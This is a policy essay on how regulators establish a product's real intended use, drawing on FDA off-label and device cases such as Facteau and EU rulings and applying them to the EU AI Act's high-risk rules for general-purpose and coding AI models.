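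*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions from primary care clinics in Quebec. Doctors entered the reason for each prescription in an electronic record, so the researchers did not have to guess it from the drug. Pharmacy Magazine's *Off-label drug use increases adverse reaction risk* reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 81% of off-label use lacked strong scientific evidence. It also reports that patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months with off-label use, compared with 12.5 with labelled use.

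The raw rate was thus 58% higher for off-label use. After adjusting for differences between the patients and their treatments, Eguale and colleagues put the gap at 44%. For off-label uses without strong scientific support, the rate was 54% higher than for labelled uses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Off label use of prescription drugs associated with adverse drug events*, while well-supported off-label uses carried about the same risk as labelled ones. The extra risk therefore seems to come from using a drug in ways that nobody has studied properly, and the label is a rough guide to which uses those are.

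The study was observational, and the adjustment may have missed something. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, Dreischulte, an outside expert, suggests that patients who receive drugs off-label are probably already more vulnerable, which may be why companies left them out of the original trials. This weakens the case that off-label prescribing caused the harm, but it doesn't justify a maker ignoring these patients, because if Dreischulte is right, they are the people a side effect is most likely to hurt.

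A smaller study, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found similar rates of adverse reactions for off-label and other prescriptions (13.0% and 13.4%). It covered 534 prescriptions for 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital. Children who took two or three drugs off-label had much higher odds of a reaction than those who took no drugs off-label, but the estimates are very imprecise, and these children may have been sicker or have taken more drugs overall. With only 22 reactions in the off-label group, the study could easily have missed a difference of the size found in Quebec.

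### Warnings about foreseeable off-label use

The FDA does not have to wait for such harm to appear. Section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act ties a 510(k) review to the proposed labelling, but it makes an exception. The exception applies when there is a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device for an intended use the proposed labelling does not identify, and that use could cause harm.

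The 2002 staff guidance describes what a reviewer does when the design of a device, or published literature about it or a similar one, points to a use missing from the label. The reviewer tells senior managers, then settles every other problem with the application before passing the concern to the director of the office. The director must personally decide whether the device meets both criteria. If it appears to meet them, the maker gets a chance to respond by telephone or in a meeting.

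The maker can persuade the director that there is no problem, or it can change the design to remove the concern about off-label use. If it does neither, the director issues a letter within 10 days of the consultation, finding the device "substantially equivalent with limitations". The letter specifies a statement that the maker must add to the precautions, warnings or contraindications, and the clearance is valid only while that statement remains in the labelling. To change or remove the statement, the maker must file a new 510(k). When another company uses the device as its predicate, the FDA should impose the same limitations on the new device, so a rival can't avoid the warning by copying the product.

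The threshold is quite low. The director must find that the off-label use is reasonably likely, but not that it will be common or has already hurt anyone. Grok Code Fast 1 would easily have met the first criterion, since xAI itself expected some general chat.

The remedy is correspondingly weak. A maker that changes only its label still gets clearance, without having to run a trial of the use that worried the FDA. The guidance also treats these cases as rare. After the sale, doctors remain free to disregard the warning, and the cotton-swab survey suggests that ordinary buyers may well do the same.

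### Restricted distribution

The FDA controls who can prescribe, dispense and receive some dangerous drugs. It does this through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme it can require of a manufacturer when labelling alone is not enough. One example is fast-acting fentanyl, which was approved for a narrow use and could be fatal outside it.

These products, which include lozenges and sprays, deliver a very strong opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already took opioids around the clock. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body has not adapted to opioids. From 2012, a joint programme required doctors to complete training, pass a knowledge test and enrol before prescribing them to outpatients. Doctor and patient had to sign an agreement, and only enrolled pharmacies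 could dispense the products.

These conditions dealt more with whether doctors knew the rule than with whether each patient met it. In 2020 the FDA changed the requirements so that prescribers had to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and added a patient registry. Anyone designing access limits for an AI model faces the same choice between approving a user once and checking what the user then does.

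### Banning a single use

The FDA can ban a device when a warning cannot make it acceptable. The issue in *Judge Rotenberg* was whether it could ban one use of a device and leave the others alone. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe disabilities, some of whom bang their heads or bite themselves badly enough to cause brain injury or blindness. The center made its own devices to give some of these patients electric shocks when they hurt themselves, and it was the only facility in the country that used shocks this way.

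In 2020 the FDA banned shock devices for self-injurious and aggressive behaviour, citing burns, tissue damage, depression and post-traumatic stress, and weak evidence of any lasting benefit. It did not ban them for people trying to give up smoking. A smoker usually controls the device, can stop when it hurts too much, and can tell a doctor about side effects. Many of the Center's patients could do none of these things, so the same technology was riskier for them.

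The D.C. Circuit struck down the ban in July 2021 by two votes to one. The majority read the law on banned devices, as it then stood, as allowing the FDA to ban a device entirely or not at all. It also relied on the protection for medical practice, reasoning that shock devices were still "legally marketed" because they remained lawful for smokers, and that the FDA could not stop a doctor from using a legally marketed device for another condition. The FDA argued that its power to ban a device entirely must include the power to ban some of its uses. The majority disagreed because Congress had specifically limited interference with doctors, and a total ban would not breach that limit.

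Srinivasan thought that "legally marketed" could just as well mean legally marketed for the use in question. The FDA already classified devices by use, as it had with the stimulators for insomnia and depression. He also argued that, under the majority's reading, if a device did great good in one use and great harm in another, the agency would have to ban both uses or allow both. It had banned devices only three times in 45 years, counting this case.

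Congress sided with Srinivasan on the result in December 2022, when it amended the law, now in the U.S. Code's *Banned devices*, to let the FDA ban a device for "one or more intended uses". The device then no longer counts as legally marketed when someone intends it for a banned use, so the doctor loses protection for that use only. The FDA must still find that the risk is unreasonable and substantial, and that new labelling either could not correct it or has not done so after notice to the maker.

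FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* (2022) objected that the change would let the FDA regulate the practice of medicine. The firm behind the blog had represented the Center in the case, but the objection has some merit, since a ban on one use does overrule doctors who believe in that use. The decision applies only to devices. According to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Loss In Device Case Might Have Implications For Agency's Work*, the statutes involved do not govern drugs, although experts expected the decision to have some effect on how the agency oversees drugs.

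The FDA has been slow to use its new power. Its *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) proposed the same ban again, with an exception for further research under the usual safeguards. RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reports an official's estimate that about 50 people had treatment plans that included or allowed for the shocks. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the agency planned a final rule for May 2026. JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reports that the deadline passed without a decision. Ten years after its first proposal, the FDA had still not ended this use of the devices, which was limited to a single institution.

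### How Europe treats uses outside the stated purpose

European law has at times given the maker's stated purpose even more weight. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. The company said the system was for research and did not put it through the conformity procedure for medical devices. A competitor, Brain Products, sued in Germany to stop the sales, arguing that a machine that investigates a bodily process is a medical device whatever its maker calls it. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (case C-219/11, 2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The judges noted that otherwise sports equipment that measures how the body is working would be a medical device too.

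The ruling left a gap. A maker could sell something with the risks of a medical device, describe its purpose as cosmetic or recreational, and stay outside the medical rules. EU legislators closed part of the gap in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Its Annex XVI lists six groups of products that must meet the regulation even though they have no intended medical purpose:

- contact lenses and other items placed in or on the eye
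- products that surgeons implant to change the body's appearance
- fillers injected under the skin
- liposuction equipment
- lasers and similar equipment for treating skin or removing hair and tattoos
- equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or magnetic fields through the skull

Legislators chose these groups because the products work like medical devices and carry similar risks. A coloured contact lens can scratch or infect an eye just as a corrective one can. The products face a stricter test in one respect, because a maker cannot offset their risks against a medical benefit. The regulation therefore allows either no risk at all or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. BioSemi's recorder would still fall outside the list, which covers equipment that stimulates the brain but not equipment that only measures its activity.

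A list of this kind is a useful precedent for AI because, for the groups it names, it bases duties on what a product does to people, regardless of its stated purpose. But someone has to notice a dangerous group and add it to the list, and until then the maker's description determines which duties apply.

Even when a device's stated purpose is narrow, the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or accidental, as well as those of the intended use. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, sets out how to do this, and the FDA also recognises it. The steps are much the same as in the ISO/IEC guide, and the manufacturer has to keep a written record of them.

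Suppose a company sells an infusion pump whose label mentions only hospitals, but knows that some patients will take it home. Its risk analysis must still cover home use. The company may conclude that the risk is acceptable, perhaps because few pumps leave the ward or because an alarm makes the likely errors harmless. A clear label can support that conclusion if it actually keeps pumps in hospitals. But the company has to record its risk estimate before it sells the pump, collect reports from users afterwards, and revise the estimate if more pumps are used at home than it expected.

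## How regulators and courts establish the real intended use

A company can label a product for a narrow use while intending a broader one. Under US drug and device law, regulators and courts determine intended use by the company's objective intent, as shown by its words and conduct. The company's own account of its intent is evidence, but it is not conclusive.

The test for intended use appears in two nearly identical regulations, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. The Federal Register (2021) contains the current text and the FDA's replies to its critics. For decades, courts have accepted evidence from a company's statements, the design of its product, the circumstances of sale and "any other relevant source".

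In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting Supreme Court justices argued that the statute depends on what a product is "intended" for, not on what its seller "claimed". The majority left the point open. The FDA's practical argument is stronger. If only claims counted, a company could escape regulation by making none, or by making false ones.

A seller's claims matter more for some products than for others. Honey has no therapeutic effect, so it is legally a drug only when someone sells it as a cure, as one seller did in the 1960s. A substance that acts on the body can be a drug even if the seller never mentions the effect.

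A distributor can also change a product's intended use by selling it for a purpose the maker did not intend, and it must then supply adequate labelling for that use. Under a similar rule for AI, Oracle would have taken on duties of its own when it advertised the medical and legal knowledge of Grok Code Fast 1.

### When the maker knows about off-label use

Companies usually know when doctors use their products off-label, and the FDA took six years to settle the legal consequences of that knowledge. Under the old regulations, a company that knew of an unapproved use had to supply adequate labelling for it. Read literally, this meant doctors could create a new legal duty for a company by changing how they prescribed its product.

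The FDA proposed deleting that sentence in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a final rule that kept the duty but made it depend on whether "the totality of the evidence" showed that the maker intended the use. Industry organisations petitioned against this the next month, calling it a new and unsupported legal standard. The FDA postponed the change twice, shelved it in March 2018, proposed a new rule in 2020 and issued the current one in August 2021.

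Under that rule, the FDA does not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that healthcare providers prescribe or use the product that way. One critic asked the FDA to delete "solely" because the word implies that knowledge can count alongside other evidence. The FDA kept the word so that knowledge could count in this way. It also rejected a proposal to count knowledge only when the unapproved use was widespread and the firm's promotion was a main cause.

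The protection covers only a company's knowledge of what healthcare providers do with a product that it may already lawfully sell for at least one medical use. It does not cover a shopkeeper who knows that customers smoke the "incense". The difference makes sense because the shop's customers have no doctor to judge the use for them. An AI developer whose logs record members of the public asking a coding model for medical advice is therefore closer to the shopkeeper than to the drug company.

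If a drug maker sends doctors extra warnings to protect patients who take a drug for an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat this as evidence that the company intends that use. If it did, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about dangers. Likewise, if a developer tests how its coding model responds to a suicidal user, an assessor should not treat the test as evidence that the developer planned to sell a companion chatbot.

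### Disclaimers that failed

A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, called the Last Place on Earth sold synthetic marijuana labelled as incense, potpourri or bath salts. The packets were also marked "not for human consumption", although the defendants knew why customers bought them. In *United States v. Carlson*, the judge told jurors to consider all the relevant information and decide what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, regardless of any claim to the contrary. The jury convicted all the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs.

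The defendant in *United States v. Dessart* used a website to sell human growth hormone, steroids and the active ingredients of Viagra, Cialis and Levitra, all "for research only". The judge told the jury that it was not bound by the seller's statements if other evidence conflicted with them. The jury convicted the seller on all 23 counts.

A court can infer a product's intended use from the setting in which it is sold, even if the product has no label. In *United States v. Travia*, a 2001 case, the government accused people of selling balloons of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) in the car park at a rock concert. The court reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the sellers had no need to label or advertise anything because buyers knew from the setting what they were getting, and that the missing label might even strengthen the case against the sellers.

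Who buys a product can be just as strong evidence of its intended use. A manufacturer in Puerto Rico denied that its latex gloves were for medical procedures. The court found that the only customer was the US government, which bought the gloves only for medical use. The gloves also came with a type of cornstarch used only for medical gloves.

In another case, the FDA relied partly on the edit history of a website. An importer had deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive component in its product, and the agency read the pattern of changes as an attempt to hide the real use.

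The FDA defends this broad approach by pointing to the harm it can stop. In *United States v. Johnson*, a man sold the active ingredient of a cough medicine for recreational use. Five of his customers died in the four months his company operated, two of them after he had learned of earlier deaths. The substance was not a controlled drug, so prosecutors relied on the FDA's authority over products intended as drugs. He received a 77-month sentence.

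These cases were fairly easy because the stated use was mostly a pretence. Coding models do write code, so an assessor will more often have to accept that the stated use is genuine and decide whether the developer also intends other uses.

### The worked example: *United States v. Facteau*

The most detailed recent case concerns a device for inflamed sinuses. In *United States v. Facteau* (Lipez, 2023), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions of William Facteau, chief executive of the device maker Acclarent, and Patrick Fabian, its vice president of sales.

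Acclarent's main products widened sinus openings with a balloon, but this did not work for the ethmoid sinuses. In January 2006, Facteau and other officers approved a project to build a device that would release the steroid Kenalog-40 into them for 14 days. Acclarent sold the resulting device as Stratus. It was a small balloon that a surgeon placed in the sinus and filled through a catheter, and the liquid seeped out through tiny pores. Acclarent matched the size of the pores to the thickness of Kenalog. Saline is much thinner, so it ran straight out, and the balloon held too little of it to do much good.

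Acclarent planned to seek clearance for Stratus in two steps, first as a spacer that would keep the sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline, and then for use with the steroid. It applied for 510(k) clearance for the first use in August 2006, and the FDA granted it a month later. In April 2007, instead of seeking clearance for the steroid, Acclarent asked to change the label so that surgeons could use saline or some "other therapeutic agent". The FDA refused. It told Acclarent that it would need a new 510(k) before marketing Stratus that way, and that the combination might also need review as a drug.

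Acclarent concluded that a new application would need clinical studies. It had to halt the first study in December 2007, when the FDA decided that it posed a significant risk to participants. The FDA approved another study in August 2008, but it stopped in July 2009 after reports of adverse events. Acclarent never completed an approved study or applied for clearance for use with Kenalog.

Acclarent sold Stratus for use with Kenalog anyway. At a conference it sponsored in July 2008, two surgeons demonstrated the device by live video and filled it with the steroid. One of them, a member of Acclarent's advisory board, also showed the audience how saline ran out of it. At a larger conference that September, Acclarent divided its booth in two. Staff on the US side did not discuss off-label uses or explain the saline use. When visitors asked what Stratus was for, these staff sent them to the international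 side, where colleagues described its use with Kenalog.

Trainers taught sales staff to ask surgeons leading questions, so that the surgeons would bring up steroids themselves. Facteau maintained that this complied with an FDA policy on answering unsolicited questions. Surgeons who bought Stratus practised with the steroid Kenalog or with coffee creamer, which looks like it. Their trainers mentioned that the device was cleared for use with saline, but the slides did not show how to use it that way. Sales from 2008 to 2011 came to $33.5 million. In March 2010, Acclarent told the FDA that most use was off-label.

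In 2016, after a thirty-day trial, a jury convicted both men on ten counts of distributing an adulterated or misbranded device. Stratus counted as adulterated or misbranded because it lacked clearance for its real intended use. The jury acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud and found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead, which made the ten convictions misdemeanours instead of felonies. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

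In *U.S. v. Facteau*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, Tyler says the executives concealed the steroid plan from the FDA. The jury's finding on intent is hard to reconcile with that description, but the misdemeanour did not require deceit. Similarly, an assessor can conclude, without accusing anyone of lying, that a developer intends a wider use than it states.

### Should only public claims count?

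Fabian argued that jurors should have considered only what Acclarent told potential customers, not its internal documents. He had some support. In 1998 another appeals court had observed that no court had ever found an intended use without claims by the manufacturer. In 2002 the FDA's chief counsel wrote that intended use "is determined with reference to marketing claims".

Lipez replied that these statements show that claims are important but don't rule out other evidence. "Objective" means that the intent must be expressed outwardly, and an internal plan meets that requirement even if no customer sees it. Prosecutors also did not need a promotional statement for each of the ten shipments, since the evidence covered the whole enterprise. The court did not decide whether the government must produce at least some marketing material, as some other courts have suggested, because there was plenty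 in *Facteau*.

Facteau's objection was nearly the opposite of Fabian's. He argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred jurors from treating truthful promotion as evidence of intended use. Together, the two arguments would have left the jury with little evidence of intended use except false or misleading advertising.

Facteau relied on *United States v. Caronia*, a 2012 Second Circuit decision about a sales representative who had promoted a drug for off-label uses. The court held that his conviction violated the First Amendment because prosecutors had treated his speech as the crime itself. In 2015, a New York district court went further in *Amarin Pharma v. FDA*, declaring that the drug maker Amarin had a right to promote an off-label use truthfully and that the government could not base a misbranding prosecution on such speech.

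The First Circuit distinguished treating speech as a crime from using it as evidence. The Supreme Court had drawn the same distinction in 1993, when it let prosecutors use a man's words to prove the racial motive for an assault. The prosecution in *Caronia* depended entirely on what the defendant had said, whereas prosecutors in *Facteau* also had evidence of the size of the product's pores and the company's plans. The *Facteau* defendants were also executives who made decisions about the product as well as talking about it. The trial judge had told jurors that they could not convict on truthful, non-misleading promotion alone, but could consider it along with the other evidence.

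According to Tyler, this was the first time the government had overcome a free-speech defence in an off-label promotion case, after more than fifteen years of losses. Prosecutors had won a similar argument about what evidence they could use against another device maker, Vascular Solutions, but the jury then acquitted the company and its chief executive.

The industry's best argument is that fear of prosecution keeps useful information from doctors. Klasmeier, in *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use*, argues that the 2021 rule gives the government more latitude against companies whose products have widespread off-label uses. Even accurate scientific speech can become evidence. Klasmeier was counsel to an industry group that had petitioned the FDA on these rules, and also signed a brief for eight drug companies in *Facteau*. The concern is still fair, because a company can't easily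 tell in advance which true statements will count against it.

A rule limited to public claims would have a worse fault, because it would reward companies for keeping their plans private. The free-speech problem is also much smaller for most people who assess AI models. A hospital that reads a developer's advertisements before deciding whether to buy a model isn't punishing anyone for speaking, though a US regulator that imposed penalties would have to take *Caronia* seriously.

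### What a company may tell doctors about unapproved uses

The FDA has tried to reduce the uncertainty with safe harbours for certain communications, which it does not intend to treat, on their own, as evidence of a new intended use. Its *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) covers companies that approach doctors with information about unapproved uses. The FDA marked the January 2025 version "not for current implementation" while the White House budget office reviewed the document's paperwork requirements.

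Under this policy, a company may share journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from digital reference services. It may add its own presentation of a publication if it also provides the publication itself. The studies must be scientifically sound and not superseded by later findings. As a warning, the FDA cites the once common belief that using drugs to suppress minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. When researchers tested this in a controlled trial, patients who took the drugs died at two and a half times the rate of those who did not.

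The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness. It should also give the approved uses, the serious risks, the study's limits, its authors' financial ties to the company, and any sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. The company should keep this material separate from advertising, on its own web page with no direct link from the promotional pages. The policy does not cover emotional appeals, such as a picture of a basket of puppies, or the use of jingles, gifts and celebrity endorsements.

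If a company follows these recommendations and knows that doctors use its product off-label, the FDA says it will not infer a new intended use from those two facts alone. This only partly answers Klasmeier's complaint, because guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

Acclarent's divided booth shows why separation is not enough without the other conditions. The company kept its steroid pitch apart from its US sales staff, but used the separation to steer customers towards an uncleared use. An AI developer could follow the better example by publishing its coding model's results on medical questions, explaining their limits, and stating clearly that it does not offer the model for medical advice. An assessor should not count that publication as selling the model for medicine.

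### Collecting the same evidence for an AI model

An assessor can use the FDA's method for a general coding model, although the FDA's regulations do not apply to one. The table lists what to collect and the closest medical precedent.

| Evidence | What to look for | Medical precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Data or human feedback added for work outside the stated field, such as medical conversations rated by doctors | Pores sized for Kenalog |
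| Advertised benchmarks | Scores in medicine, law or general chat used to sell the model | Claims that honey is a cure |
| Sales channels | Placement in a consumer app, or customers with little need for code | Gas sold at a concert; gloves with one medical customer |
| Documentation | Example prompts, recommended settings, and changes between versions | Slides that never showed the saline use; the importer's deleted text |
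| Internal plans | Product roadmaps, revenue forecasts and sales training | Acclarent's two-step plan |
| Known use | Usage logs, support requests and customer case studies | Acclarent's letter to the FDA in 2010 |

The regulations refer to intended uses in the plural, and a product can have several. Proving that a developer built a model for coding therefore does not prove that coding was its only intended use. Under the FDA's method, xAI's statement that customers could also use Grok Code Fast 1 for general chat is evidence of a second intended use, even if xAI expected few customers to use it that way.

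Internal plans are probably the most informative evidence. If a company's forecasts depend on customers who don't write software, the coding label describes only part of the business. An assessor should also look for a plan like Acclarent's, in which a developer releases a model under a narrow description to avoid certain tests and opens it to everyone soon afterwards. It is not wrong to plan a wider release for later. Acclarent's executives broke the law because the company sold the device for the second use before it was cleared for that use.

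The analogy is weakest for design. Acclarent deliberately matched the pores to the steroid, which made Stratus nearly useless with saline. A coding model's medical knowledge may have a more innocent explanation, because broad training gives language models abilities that nobody planned to sell. A high score on a medical test therefore shows that the model could help someone with a medical question, but not that the developer meant to attract such users.

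During the FDA's rulemaking, device makers argued that treating design as evidence of intended use could discourage products with several possible uses. According to the Federal Register, the FDA replied that it had long considered design and that this had not held back new technology. The objection has more force for AI because nearly every large language model can do many things. An assessor who treated general ability as proof of intent would have to reject nearly every claim to a narrow purpose, including honest ones.

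A developer's deliberate choices are better evidence of intended use. If it pays doctors to improve a coding model's medical answers, it is funding a use outside the label. Removing a restriction can be equally strong evidence. The FDA may leave a medical device's software function out of its review if the maker has locked it, but the maker must get any necessary clearance before unlocking it. By analogy, if a coding tool lets users only edit files, its developer can reasonably cite that limit to support its stated intended use. If the developer later adds an open chat box, the assessor should re-examine that claim.

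Under the 2021 rule, a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its product off-label is not enough by itself to establish intent. An AI developer could fairly argue that it likewise should not have to answer for every unusual use customers try. But a developer often has more control over how customers use its model than a drug company has over doctors. If it sees thousands of medical conversations in its logs, it can warn users, restrict the product or test the model for that use. If it does none of these and starts reporting the extra traffic to investors as growth, its knowledge becomes part of a stronger case that it intends the medical use.

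Assessors differ in how much of this evidence they can see. The prosecutors in *Facteau* had internal company documents and had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. A developer's own safety staff may be able to read the same kinds of documents, and they don't need such strong proof. A buyer usually sees only the public material, but can compare old and new versions and ask the developer to state in writing which customers it is seeking and what it knows about their use. If the developer won't answer, the label may still be accurate, but the buyer has no good reason to rely on it.

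## AI rules that depend on the provider's stated purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, a company decides largely through its own documents whether its AI system counts as "high-risk". High-risk systems carry duties that include risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). A company can therefore lawfully avoid these duties through the intended use it states. How much its wording counts is still unsettled, because the duties do not apply until December 2027 and the European Commission's guidance on the question is a draft.

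Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

### How a system becomes high-risk

In the European Commission's text, *Article 6* sets out two routes by which AI can be classed as high-risk. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. An example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

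The other route is Annex III, a list of uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only particular uses under each heading count, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or rating a person's credit. The list is exhaustive and does not include writing software, though the Commission can add to it.

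The European Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it is high-risk under Annex III. A CV-sorting tool still falls under Annex III if a person reviews every output, because its purpose is still to sort CVs. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so it does not matter whether anyone has started using it. If the stated purpose includes none of the uses listed in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk by this route, even if some customers use it for one of them.

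Two systems built on the same model can therefore fall into different classes. In one of the Commission's examples, a system assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets and financial statements. It is outside the class as long as the provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. US regulators similarly put brain stimulators for insomnia and for depression in different classes.

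The product route depends less on purpose than Annex III does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component so that a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. However, it kept the original Act's second test, under which a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. Functions that serve only convenience or efficiency are excluded unless their failure would put people at risk, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by describing a dangerous function as a convenience.

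### The exemption for narrow tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape the class if its part in the decision is small enough. It must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment or influencing it without proper human review
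- prepare material for an assessment that someone else will make

"Narrow" here describes the system's role in a decision, not how specialised the model is. In the Commission's example, software that scans visa files and sorts them into fixed folders may be exempt, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that starts to influence the outcome. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work, can never use the exemption.

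The European Commission wants regulators to read these conditions narrowly. It would also assess linked components together, so a provider could not split a hiring tool into harmless-looking modules, or into a chain of actions by an AI agent, and claim the exemption for each.

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in the EU database. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. A provider that says a listed use was never part of its purpose doesn't have to write down its reasons or register the system, even though this claim is broader. An assessor may therefore have to ask for reasoning that the Act doesn't require the provider to keep.

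### Why foreseeable misuse comes second

The Act also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for high-risk systems. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, the provider first identifies the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It then estimates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and adopts measures against the risks it has found. These steps cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

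Suppose a company sells a writing assistant for marketing copy and learns that some small firms use it to rank job applicants. If marketing really is its only purpose, the assistant is not high-risk, and Article 9 does not require the company to study what happens to those applicants. A company that sells a tool for ranking applicants does have to consider misuse, such as employers using the same scores to choose whom to dismiss. The applicants ranked by the writing assistant may be at greater risk, since nobody designed or tested it for that use.

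This gap is real, but there is a reason for it. People can misuse almost any general assistant for hiring, lending or marking exams. If foreseeable misuse alone made a system high-risk, nearly all general assistants would qualify, and the high-risk list would no longer distinguish the systems that need most attention. EU legislators have made foreseeability part of the test for one narrow group of harms, in the new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

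### The exemption that the Council proposed in 2022

General-purpose systems are hard to fit into a law whose rules depend on a system's purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to address this in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022. The position would have applied the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission was to adapt later, to general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them. A provider could have avoided these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses.

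That exemption, in a proposed Article 4c, applied only if the provider excluded the uses explicitly and in good faith, in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The exclusion would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that found out about misuse on the market also had to take proportionate steps to stop it, taking account of its scale and seriousness.

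Read literally, the condition about expected misuse would have denied the exemption to nearly every popular assistant, because its provider can be fairly sure that someone will use it for hiring. A looser reading would have let a provider avoid its obligations by adding a paragraph of legal text. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, warned against this in an April 2023 policy brief with more than 50 signatories, arguing that developers should not be able to shed responsibility through a standard disclaimer.

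Legislators dropped the exemption during the negotiations. The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that depend on the model instead of on a prediction about its uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. But an explicit exclusion still has some effect under Article 25, which covers customers who change a system's purpose.

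### When a customer changes the purpose

In the European Commission's text, under *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of an existing system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that turns a coding assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants therefore takes on the provider's duties, and the original company stops being the provider of that specific system.

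The original company must normally give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The July 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them. But the duties do not apply if the company has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, even if a customer then does so. This exemption is roughly what remains of the Council's idea, which would have let such an exclusion spare the company the high-risk requirements themselves.

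A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model built into it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, but has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses.

Making the employer responsible is partly fair, since it chose the use and knows the applicants. However, the employer is also the party least able to test the model, and it may get no help from the original company if that company has excluded the use. A personnel manager who pastes CVs into a chat window probably doesn't know that the firm may have become a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that operators need to anticipate which changes will trigger new duties, and that the purpose of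 general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify.

### What the 2026 draft requires of an exclusion

The European Commission addressed that difficulty in the draft guidelines it published on 19 May 2026, which cover intended purpose in paragraphs 10 to 14. Paragraph 10 restates the Act's definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously, including each context in which they intend it to be used.

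Paragraph 12, the important one for specialised models, covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems. The Commission would read all the provider's materials together: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. If these present a system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat its purpose as including those uses, which would make the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's abilities make such uses "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

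An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the excluded use. Any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". US courts took a similar approach to packets of synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption". However, the Commission looks mainly at what the provider publishes or agrees with customers, while a US prosecutor can also use private sales plans.

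Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself and national authorities supervise it. Paragraph 14 notes that distributors and deployers can become providers under Article 25.

### Three products under the draft

The effect of paragraph 12 is easier to see with examples. The three products below are invented.

A company sells a plug-in that proposes changes to the file open in a code editor. The manual, website and contract all describe programming, and the manual rules out hiring, lending and the other listed uses. A recruiter could still paste CVs into a file and ask for a ranking. Under the draft, the plug-in is not high-risk, because the company has limited its purpose consistently. The recruiter's employer may become a provider.

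The result changes if the company adds a dashboard that scores each programmer's work to help managers decide on promotions, even though the product is still entirely about code. Managing employees in this way is a listed use. The dashboard also profiles people by evaluating their performance, so the exemption for narrow tasks does not apply.

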